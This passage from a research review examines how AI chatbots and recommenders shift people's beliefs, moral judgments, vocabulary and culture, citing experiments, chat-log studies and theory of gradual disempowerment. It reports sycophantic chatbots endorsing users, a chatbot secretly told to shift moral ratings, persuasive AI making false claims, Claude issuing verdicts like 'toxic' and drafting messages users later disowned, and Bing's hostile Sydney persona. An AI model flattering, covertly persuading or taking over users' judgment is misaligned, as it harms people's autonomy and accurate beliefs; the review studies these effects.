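People switched to other people's answers nearly three times as often when they thought the answers came from an AI. So part of the loop's strength came from AI's reputation, which could rise or fall as people gain experience with it.

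Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second program on answers from the people the first had influenced, so the loop ran only once. A program trained on the last block, when 61% of answers were "more sad", would probably have been even more biased. But people also corrected themselves with practice, and over half of the original 3-point bias came from the first quarter of the trials. Answers from experienced participants would have given the program less bias to amplify.

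In a second task, an accurate algorithm improved people's judgment about as much as a biased one distorted it, relative to how they had done alone. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots was going from left to right. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, while one that was always right cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so asking users how much an assistant has changed their views may miss some of its effect.

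Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager out of six faces. Those who saw the pictures chose a White man 32% of the time beforehand and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. The experiment was one-way, since participants' choices didn't go back into Stable Diffusion.

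All three tasks measured beliefs rather than values. Someone who comes to expect financial managers to be White men may still want the profession to be open to everyone. Glickman and Sharot also didn't test whether any of the changes lasted.

### Groups of people and AI agents

AI agents and people can also influence each other without retraining if the agents read and respond to what people write. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) placed AI agents and 879 participants in five-by-five grids, where they repeatedly chose, changed and shared stories. The AI-only grids produced the most varied stories at first, but over time the stories in the mixed grids became more varied, partly because the AI agents kept little of the original stories. The population models, by contrast, predicted that AI would make people more alike.

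Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used the same kind of grid to study political opinions. Over eight rounds, participants chose and revised statements on a polarizing topic. Half-human, half-AI grids ended up the least polarized, while neighbors in human-only grids agreed with each other less. Simple averaging would have put the mixed grids between the human-only and AI-only ones, so it wouldn't explain this result. But people may have chosen milder statements without changing their private opinions, and Gaubert and colleagues call the results preliminary.

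### Writing help and recommendations

The other experiments test influence in only one direction. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* describes an early one from 2023, in which people wrote a post about social media with an assistant whose suggestions were either favorable or critical. Afterward, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said that social media was good for society. People without an opinionated assistant were evenly split, with 33% saying it was not good. Participants took the survey right after writing, so some may have been staying consistent with what they had just written.

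A warning may not prevent this effect. Teng and colleagues cite a more recent study in which a biased writing assistant shifted participants' attitudes even though the researchers had told them about the bias.

Recommendations can reduce a bias as well as strengthen it. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) had 782 people choose character traits to fit photographs of strangers, first alone and then with what they believed was AI advice. When the advice matched gender stereotypes, people's choices became more stereotyped. When it contradicted them, the bias disappeared and even reversed, although this advice influenced people less than the stereotyped advice did. Advice that contradicted stereotypes worked better when GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each person than when participants saw only a list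 of traits.

The advice was on the screen while people made their choices, so this experiment, unlike the face experiment, can't show whether they had learned a new way of judging strangers or were following a suggestion.

### Flattering advice

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on sycophancy, including the one described earlier, in which 800 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot. In the other two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where other users had decided that the person was in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed the person's behavior or agreed with Reddit's verdict. The endorsement made them surer that they were in the right, by 2.1 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.6 in the other. It also made them less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.3 and 1.0 points. Both effects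 were smaller when people discussed real conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them.

Telling participants that the reply came from a person instead of an AI made no significant difference to either outcome, although the same kind of label had mattered in the face experiment. People may defer to an AI on a visual task because they think it sees better than they do, but they may enjoy hearing that they were right no matter who says it.

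Some of the effect may come from criticism in the comparison group. In the two Reddit experiments, participants who weren't flattered received a reply that sided with people who had judged the behavior wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared flattery with a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that the harm of a flattering chatbot depends on what the user would otherwise have heard, though it isn't a failed replication of Cheng and colleagues, who asked different questions.

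Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few long randomized trials of AI advice. For three weeks, 1,364 people either had no assigned chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group was:

- less satisfied with their social interactions in real life, at 5.51 points out of 7 against 5.70;
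- closer to being as willing to ask the AI for advice as to ask friends and family, with the gap 0.37 points smaller;
- no different in how much time they spent with other people;
- no different in intellectual humility, meaning their readiness to accept that they might be wrong.

The trial therefore found a shift in whom participants preferred to ask for advice, but none in humility, which is closer to a lasting value. The differences are small, and three weeks may be too short for people to start withdrawing from friends. When another 500 participants tried all three chatbot styles without labels, 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

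### Persuasion and correction

Chatbots can change political opinions more effectively than expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they agreed with a UK policy position, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that argued for the position.

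Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the AI raised agreement by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It then did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

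False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up. So people can be persuaded without becoming better informed.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

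Whether people agree with a policy depends on what they believe it would do and what they think should happen. Conversations with more factual claims tended to shift opinions further, so a large part of the change was probably in beliefs about what the policies would do. The donation experiment measured behavior, but a single donation is weak evidence that someone has come to care more about children abroad.

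The same ability can also correct false beliefs. In the experiment on conspiracy theories mentioned earlier, Costello and colleagues used personalized conversations with GPT-4 to reduce belief in them, and the effect lasted at least two months. The effect on policy opinions was measured after ten months, so the two results don't show which effect lasts longer. Corrections could be more durable if people who learn why a particular claim is false have little reason to return to it, while new arguments about a policy keep arriving.

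Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a conversation corrects or misleads someone therefore depends on what the developer or user told the AI to argue. The experiments show that AI can move people toward the truth, but not that it usually will.

### Moral judgments

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring values directly. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint of 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. Participants discussed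 four other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

Ratings of acts that participants had considered serious fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people in the analysis of stricter views, ratings of milder acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

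The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to move when people answer the same question twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this regression to the mean as an explanation. But the control ratings initially averaged about 5.5, so movements towards the middle from above and below could have canceled out in that average. A stronger design would have the chatbot argue in a randomly chosen direction, so that it sometimes pushed people towards the extremes.

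Even if the shifts are real, the title goes beyond what the experiment measured. A participant might judge the manager less harshly after hearing that small firms often rely on family, while still valuing fairness as much as before. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts also didn't change consistently. To show a change in values, Teng and colleagues would have needed to find the same leniency in cases the chatbot had never discussed.

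### Repeated use and repeated training

A single conversation may not matter much if only a seventh of its effect remains after ten months. But someone who asks a chatbot for advice every day is influenced again before the last conversation's effect has faded. In the population models, this repetition allows a weak influence to hold people back for years.

The experiments give mixed evidence about whether AI influence builds up over time. In the face task, people's bias grew over 300 trials. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people in the sycophantic group felt increasingly understood by the AI, but they didn't become more certain of their own views from session to session. The chatbots in this study kept no memory of earlier conversations. Many commercial assistants do, and memory could strengthen either result.

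Researchers can't easily study years of use by extending these trials, because participants would drop out and those without a chatbot would still talk to friends who had one. Repeated training is easier to study, because a laboratory can train a small model on one group's answers and show its output to another group within days. Researchers could adapt the face experiment to moral judgments by asking people to judge a set of dilemmas, training a model on their answers, and having new people discuss similar dilemmas with the model before judging them.

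Researchers could run two versions of this experiment, one in which they retrain the model on each new group and one in which they keep the original model throughout. If judgments moved further in the retrained version, the difference would be the effect of the feedback loop.

Researchers could test whether a model's influence survives after the model is removed. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) uses a similar design for a puzzle, in which each generation of participants learns from demonstrators in the previous one. It hypothesizes that people in lines that began with an AI will still do better in the final generation. A good puzzle strategy can spread because it earns a higher score. Moral views have no such score, so one that began with a chatbot would survive only if people found it convincing enough to pass on.

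## Evidence from real conversations, speech and writing

Since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, its influence on users has left traces in chat logs, podcasts and published writing. Neither chatbot use nor the timing of new versions was randomly assigned, so researchers have to estimate from these records what would have happened otherwise.

### Chat logs before and after a new model

Qiu and colleagues looked for the feedback loop behind their lock-in theorem in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over about a year. If the models return people's own ideas to them, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied. This decline in variety should also speed up whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

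To measure variety, they had a language model pick out about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations. Clustering software then arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips and broad categories near the root. Two concepts are closely related if a small branch contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in the smallest branch that contains a given pair, the diversity score for a set of messages is:

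1 − log(average of T/B) / log(T)

The score is 1 if no two concepts are related and 0 if all are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if, for every pair, the smallest branch containing both has 1,000 concepts.

Exact repeats have a large effect on this score because the formula averages T/B before taking the logarithm. In the same tree, if all the other pairs are unrelated, the score is 0.67 when 1 pair in 10,000 is identical and 0.33 when 1 in 100 is. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that opened with the same text as more than 75 others. Most of these came from people using the site to run their own software. Smaller groups of repeated prompts would have stayed in.

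Qiu and colleagues' main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The variety of all concepts fell in both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have changed which tasks they gave each model, but they doubt that this explains the difference in value-laden concepts.

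To measure the effect of new versions, they used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in the slope of a trend. Suppose traffic in a town grows by 1% a month until a bridge opens, and by 3% a month afterward. Population and income also affect traffic, but they rarely change pace in the same week a bridge opens, so the bridge is the most likely cause.

The site switched model versions three times in the usable data, and on the main measure the trend in variety turned downward each time. Results on the other measures were less consistent. For the switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, only two of the six measures showed a significant downturn, and one changed in the opposite direction.

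A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for the individual user, the date, their language and how long they had been using the site. All six estimates of the effect of new versions were negative, but only two were significant. Both came from measures that Qiu and colleagues consider secondary because they don't account for how topics relate to one another. The estimate from the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07). All six estimates use the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

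Several other explanations could produce the same downturns:

- The users may have changed. People who joined after a switch could have had narrower interests. The per-user analysis addresses this, but only for the heaviest users.
- The product changed. If a new version was better at some tasks or refused more requests, people would have asked it for different things without thinking differently.
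- Outside events, such as an election or the start of a school term, may have happened near a switch.
- Users may have taken some of their questions to other companies' chatbots. Qiu and colleagues think this unlikely to explain a sudden bend, because competitors' releases did not coincide with the switches.

They call their evidence early-stage and write that they don't yet know why the drops occurred.

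The score also measures which concepts people mention, not what they think about them. Two users who ask for help arguing opposite sides of the abortion debate will mention many of the same concepts, and they could come to agree completely without changing the score. If everyone argued about one court case for a month, that would look like a loss of diversity.

### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

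A word that ChatGPT favors can appear in someone's writing because they pasted it there, so Yakura and colleagues studied speech. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 podcast episodes, which they selected with a program trained to tell spontaneous from scripted talk.

They had GPT models edit thousands of older human texts and noted which words the models added most often. For each favored word, they combined the comparison words into a "synthetic control", a weighted blend that closely matches the word's use in the six years before ChatGPT. They estimate ChatGPT's effect as any gap that opened between the word and its blend after the launch.

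The 44% rise in "delve" described earlier was in science and technology podcasts (plausible range 22% to 63%). Use of the word rose about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, and fell slightly in sports podcasts. This is roughly what one would expect if the word spread from people who read a lot of AI-assisted text.

By the most recent months, "delve" had fallen to 15% below its expected level in science and technology and to 35% below in the general sample, where it had hardly risen. Many people who never picked up the word may have learned to avoid it.

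The increase extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that GPT models favored most, 28 became more common in speech after ChatGPT's launch, 13 of them clearly, while two clearly declined. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected levels. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

The podcast data cover only English and people who choose to speak in public, and they can't show how a speaker picked up a word. It might have come from ChatGPT, from an article someone wrote with its help or from another guest. The picture-guessing game with 496 people shows that people can pick up words directly from a chatbot. In a final test, players chose between two names for an object and picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. But the game tested their memory after only three minutes of unrelated puzzles.

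People can adopt a word without adopting a value. Someone who "delves into" a question wants the same thing from it as someone who "explores" it. "Meticulous" expresses approval, but people can say it of a forger as well as a surgeon. A value would affect what someone was willing to give up, and would usually last longer than the three years or so in which "delve" rose and fell.

The study shows that people can pick up a habit from a machine without noticing. Yakura and colleagues ask whether more consequential ways of thinking could spread the same way. Words that contain a judgment would test this better than "delve", because a woman who learns from a chatbot to call her partner "narcissistic" has also accepted a judgment of him.

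### Signs of distortion in Claude conversations

Verdicts of this kind appear in a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave people "situationally disempowered". They illustrate the term with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could disempower this person in three ways:

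- Distorted beliefs: the person comes to think that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- Distorted value judgments: the person knows what the forest is, but gives in to the AI's view that economic needs come first.
- Distorted actions: the person wants to protect the forest, but has the AI write a public comment that doesn't express this.

The researchers took their idea of values from Schwartz. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could have disempowered the user. The potential for distorted value judgments counted as moderate if the user regularly asked the AI what is right or wrong, and severe if the user handed over moral judgment altogether. To protect privacy, Claude models rated and summarized the conversations. The models also checked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred, such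 as regret.

| What the conversation could distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. Moderate or severe potential was much more common on personal subjects, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases.

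In the conversations that could distort value judgments, users typically asked for a verdict ("am I wrong") and Claude gave one, sometimes calling a partner "toxic" or telling the user to leave. Users rarely objected. In the conversations that could distort actions, Claude usually wrote a message that the user sent unchanged. Some users came back and said "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of value judgments, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. Their method depends on users expressing recognition or regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really shifted would probably be content with the advice. They acknowledge that people can lose touch with their values for years before noticing. Their separate analysis of user ratings, described below, does include some conversations with signs of distorted value judgments.

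The rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and confusing moderate with severe still counts as within one level. Errors also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If Claude wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% rate.

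The trend analysis used more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation. New Claude models came out around that time, but users may also have become more open about their troubles, or ratings may have come increasingly from people with personal problems as Claude made fewer plain errors.

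Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions, even when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when there were signs of distorted value judgments or actions, but this is partly a result of how those signs were defined, since they included regret. The overall pattern matches the higher ratings that Cheng and colleagues found for flattering answers.

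A developer that trained directly on these ratings would therefore risk encouraging such conversations. But developers often train a separate "preference model" to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgment. Picking the highest-scoring answers didn't much change how common disempowering replies were, so this model neither reproduced nor corrected the bias in the raw ratings.

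### Whether people's writing is becoming more alike

Traces of AI are clearest in writing, though writing is also the weakest evidence of what people think. *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites estimates that, by early 2024, up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts showed signs of AI editing and some words typical of AI had become up to 28 times as common as expected in biomedical abstracts. It also cites work which found that people who write with a language model produce texts with more similar content.

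*The convergence paradox* describes a study in which individual texts became more creative while the set as a whole became less varied. Suppose ten students ask the same chatbot for a story idea and it suggests a lighthouse keeper to seven of them. All seven may write better stories than they would have alone, and none has a reason to refuse the suggestion. Only the teacher, who reads all ten stories, can see that so many are alike.

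Homogenization is therefore a property of a collection of texts, and it doesn't show that the writers' minds have become more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that the risk extends from language to people's perspectives and reasoning. It also points out that developers increasingly use language models to write training data for later ones, which could pass the sameness on. The risk to reasoning is plausible, but to show that reasoning had narrowed, researchers would have to test people when they aren't using a language model, as Yakura and colleagues did for vocabulary.

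### The "knowledge collapse" study

In October 2026, Cawley (2026), in *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity*, reported on research that warned of a global "knowledge collapse". The story goes back to a September press release, the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). The release in turn links to a paper that first appeared in October 2025, by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), *What and Whose Knowledge?*

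Wright and colleagues collected real data, but only on chatbots' answers, with no human users. They gave 27 language models 200 versions of a request, such as "write me an essay about", on each of 155 topics. They split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped together claims with the same meaning. Their diversity score is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the actual set. Four equally common claims score 4, but if one makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, the score is about 2.6.

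Every model scored lower for variety than a set of up to 40 web pages from a Google search on the same topic. GPT-5 came closest, averaging 2,621 compared with 3,110 for the search. The paper reports that the search results were 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's answers, which makes GPT-5's answers about 16% less varied. The university and some news reports, including NDTV's *Narrower Range, Uniform Responses*, instead describe them as at least 18.7% less varied. Wright and colleagues think the true gap is larger, because their method for making the samples comparable favored the models.

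Neither score measures what one person sees. Few people read 40 pages on a topic or ask a chatbot about it 200 times. If most people read only the first search result, they might all see the same page.

Over the three years that Wright and colleagues studied, newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, with Alibaba's Qwen family the main exception. This is the opposite of the predicted collapse, in which, as NDTV explains it, models trained on the uniform text of earlier models would produce still more uniform text, and the range of available information would shrink with each generation. Letting a model consult web pages before answering raised its score by about 70% on average, but that gain could disappear if AI-generated text came to dominate the web.

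A model's answers can also be varied overall and still favor some groups' knowledge over others'. Wright and colleagues compared eight countries and found that for five of them, the models' answers about national figures and events drew significantly more on English Wikipedia than on Wikipedia in the local language. For none of the eight did the answers draw significantly more on the local-language version. The researchers asked their questions in English, so the result applies to people who do the same.

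### Which half of the loop each study observes

None of these studies follows an influence from people to a model and back to people.

| Study | AI's influence on people | People's influence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues (WildChat) | Inferred from changes in users' messages after each switch | Assumed |
| Yakura and colleagues (podcasts) | Estimated for vocabulary | Suggested by a later change in GPT models |
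| Sharma and colleagues (Claude) | Possible effects within single conversations | Ratings and a test of one preference model |
| Wright and colleagues (knowledge collapse) | Not observed | Not observed |

Qiu and colleagues designed the WildChat analysis to capture the whole feedback loop between ChatGPT and its users, but they don't know what OpenAI trained each new version on. They assume that each version learned from people's recent conversations and that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. The trend could have changed in the same way if a new version had learned nothing from users but worked differently from the previous one.

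After people began to mock the word "delve", later GPT models came to use it less than human writers do. This is the clearest sign of influence in both directions. Yakura and colleagues attribute the drop to OpenAI's reaction, but their evidence is mainly the timing. If they are right, OpenAI corrected the overuse because people noticed and disliked it. A shift in moral judgment might be harder to notice, and users who liked the result would have no reason to complain.

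Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could get better evidence by running randomized trials in their own products. A company could, for example, give some users a model trained on recent user feedback and others a model trained without it, then compare how each group's messages change over several months. Outside researchers could randomize part of the loop with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, but only the company can change what the next model is trained on.

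## Culture and institutions as channels of influence

No experiment can follow a whole society for decades, so researchers who study how AI might change a society's values reason from history and social theory. Their accounts can include people who have never used a chatbot. Such a person may still read news that a journalist wrote with one, follow workplace rules that a manager drafted with one, and send their children to teachers who plan lessons with one.

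### How AI enters cultural evolution

Researchers who study cultural evolution define culture as information that people learn from one another and that affects their behavior. This includes values as well as recipes and tools. Culture changes as people come up with different ideas (variation), pass them on (transmission) and adopt some more often than others (selection). *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI is changing all three processes.

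AI can affect how ideas about raising children vary, spread and get selected. It adds variation if it combines advice from traditions that rarely come into contact. It plays a part in transmission when a new father asks a chatbot, instead of his mother, how strict to be, and in selection when a video feed ranks one parenting style above another. People also select among AI systems through the ratings they give and the products they keep using.

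Language models could increase or reduce cultural variety. They can help to revive dying languages, but they work badly for communities with little written material, so people who let a model edit their writing may lose some of what made it distinctive. Brinkmann and colleagues call their list of possible effects tentative. Their framework classifies effects but does not predict which will occur, so it is consistent with either outcome.

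Later work extends the framework to groups of AI systems that include no people. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that populations of AI agents already meet the conditions for evolution, since agents differ in their underlying models and instructions. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a rival view from Farrell and colleagues, who compare large models to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press. On this view, a model summarizes and reorganizes what people have already produced and loses some of it, so the main concern would be whose culture it leaves out.

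### Go players after AlphaGo

The best-documented case comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to enclose territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It played one move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained on no human games and learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

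In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a similar program, KataGo, to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move that took a game into a new sequence scored about 0.61 points below other moves on the quality index. Afterward, the gap shrank to about 0.09 points.

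Memorizing the program's moves can't explain all of this improvement. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's preferred choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games no longer match any sequence in the records.

A natural experiment supports the claim that AI caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a comparison between Korean players who were in the army without access to a superhuman program and peers who had one. Only the peers improved significantly.

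More novelty doesn't necessarily mean more variety, because a move never played before can become common within a month. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 human games since 1600, mainly their first two moves. The variety of openings was lowest in 2012, before AlphaGo and after players had formed fewer, larger communities. It rose moderately after AlphaGo. In 2018 the mix of openings changed unusually fast, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level, and no new families of openings appeared.

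These findings are compatible because players can explore new moves within familiar openings. Go players also began to play more like the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) cites research in which human moves matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often after such a program became public in 2017. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) finds that professionals now keep more parts of the board dependent on one another, as the programs do. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that strategies on an online chess platform became less varied as players gained experience with AI analysis.

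Go is an encouraging case partly because its rules decide who wins, a check that moral views lack. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many human openings on its own, which suggests that people and machines were both learning something about the game. Go is not a full feedback loop, however, because a program that learns only from its own games can influence human players but is not influenced by them.

The records of moves can't show whether players' values changed. Beheim points out that the programs optimize only for winning, not for elegance or excitement. A player who once admired a beautiful losing game might come to see only its mistakes.

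### What recommender systems add

Recommenders learn from the people they influence. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) propose a new field to study this feedback loop. They acknowledge that the press, radio and television also changed with society, but argue that recommenders reach more parts of life, persuade better through personalization, record what people do, learn faster and produce more complex interactions.

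Many of their examples show how choices that suit each person can have bad collective results. In 2017, navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents couldn't get out of their driveways. Recommendations in online shops can make each customer's purchases more varied while reducing the variety across all customers. Similarly, a chatbot can improve each student's story while making the stories more alike.

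A simulation of predictive policing shows the loop most clearly. The software sends officers where it predicts the most crime, the officers find more crime because they are there, and their reports are used to update the software. Over time its estimates of crime drift away from the historical record. A small correction for crimes found where the software had sent officers made a large difference. The assistant in the road example would have needed the same kind of correction.

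Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies of the whole feedback loop. Researchers usually have data on people's choices but not on the recommendations that preceded them or on when companies retrained their systems. They mostly measure clicks, purchases and routes, which reveal little about values. The evidence does show that a system can serve each user well and still harm the group, but it may not apply to chatbots, which write their own answers.

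### Institutions that need people

AI could also make people's values matter less without changing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions have served people partly because they depended on people. Voting and boycotts are visible ways to influence an institution, but its need for workers, taxpayers and audiences may influence it more. People overlook this need because they have never seen a society without it.

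| System | How it has depended on people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, whose wages pay for much of what firms sell | AI does the work, and less money reaches households |
| State | Governments need taxes, soldiers, and officials who can refuse orders | AI profits supply the taxes, and machines do the policing |
| Culture | Ideas survive only if people hold them and pass them on | AI systems create ideas and spread them to one another |

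In the double-stagnation model, institutions change slowly because they follow public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions may no longer need to follow it. Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a partial precedent. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, which leaves them freer to ignore everyone else.

An idea that ruined the communities that held it has tended to disappear with them, which gave culture a rough safeguard. If AI systems could keep such an idea in circulation, it might survive the communities it ruined. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers wrote about it, and the stories entered the training data of later models. Even Meta's unrelated Llama 3.1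 could imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This shows that one model's behavior can reach other models through the public, but the imitation is weak evidence of an idea thriving among machines, because language models can imitate many well-known characters.

### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed this change and tried to stop it, each remedy would rely more on another institution that is also under pressure. For example, if AI takes people's jobs, the state can tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens who once funded the government would then depend on it, so the government would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their work. Companies that profit from the change could also use their money to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

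Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Optimists can point out that these machines made most people richer, but people won't be able to move to new tasks in the same way if AI can do those too. Owning shares in AI companies might protect people's incomes, but not necessarily their influence. England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

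A harder objection is that, historically, needing people's labor has not been enough to make institutions serve them, and has not always been necessary. Slave economies depended on enslaved people's labor and gave them no say. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. The argument survives in a weaker form, in which people who provide something valuable have leverage if they are free to withhold it. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still needs human officials and soldiers, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither.

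*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. If institutions decayed badly enough, they might be unable to support that progress. This would interrupt the process, though perhaps not in a welcome way.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create, though they offer no forecast that would settle the question. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome. If they are right, making each assistant faithful to its user would not be enough to prevent it.

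### Communities that never agree

Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, doubt that human values will ever converge, whereas much of this discussion treats them as a single thing that AI could serve or distort. They compare society to a patchwork quilt and see progress as finding ways for different communities to live together as the quilt grows. On this view, an AI should learn what is appropriate in each setting instead of looking for one set of values behind them all. This conflicts with coherent extrapolated volition, which depends on people reaching at least some agreement after reflection.

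Leibo and colleagues respond to the charge of relativism by arguing that norms vary, but researchers can still rigorously study how societies learn, adapt and resolve conflicts, just as a quilt needs sound stitching whatever its pattern. This gives them a limited standard, because a caste system can keep the peace for centuries by teaching those at the bottom not to complain. They would need some further principle to say that such a society should change.

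Homogenization looks worse if lasting disagreement is normal, because an AI that makes people's views more alike may be wearing away differences that let each community live in its own way. If people disagree only because some of them are mistaken, the same AI may be helping.

### How earlier technologies changed morals

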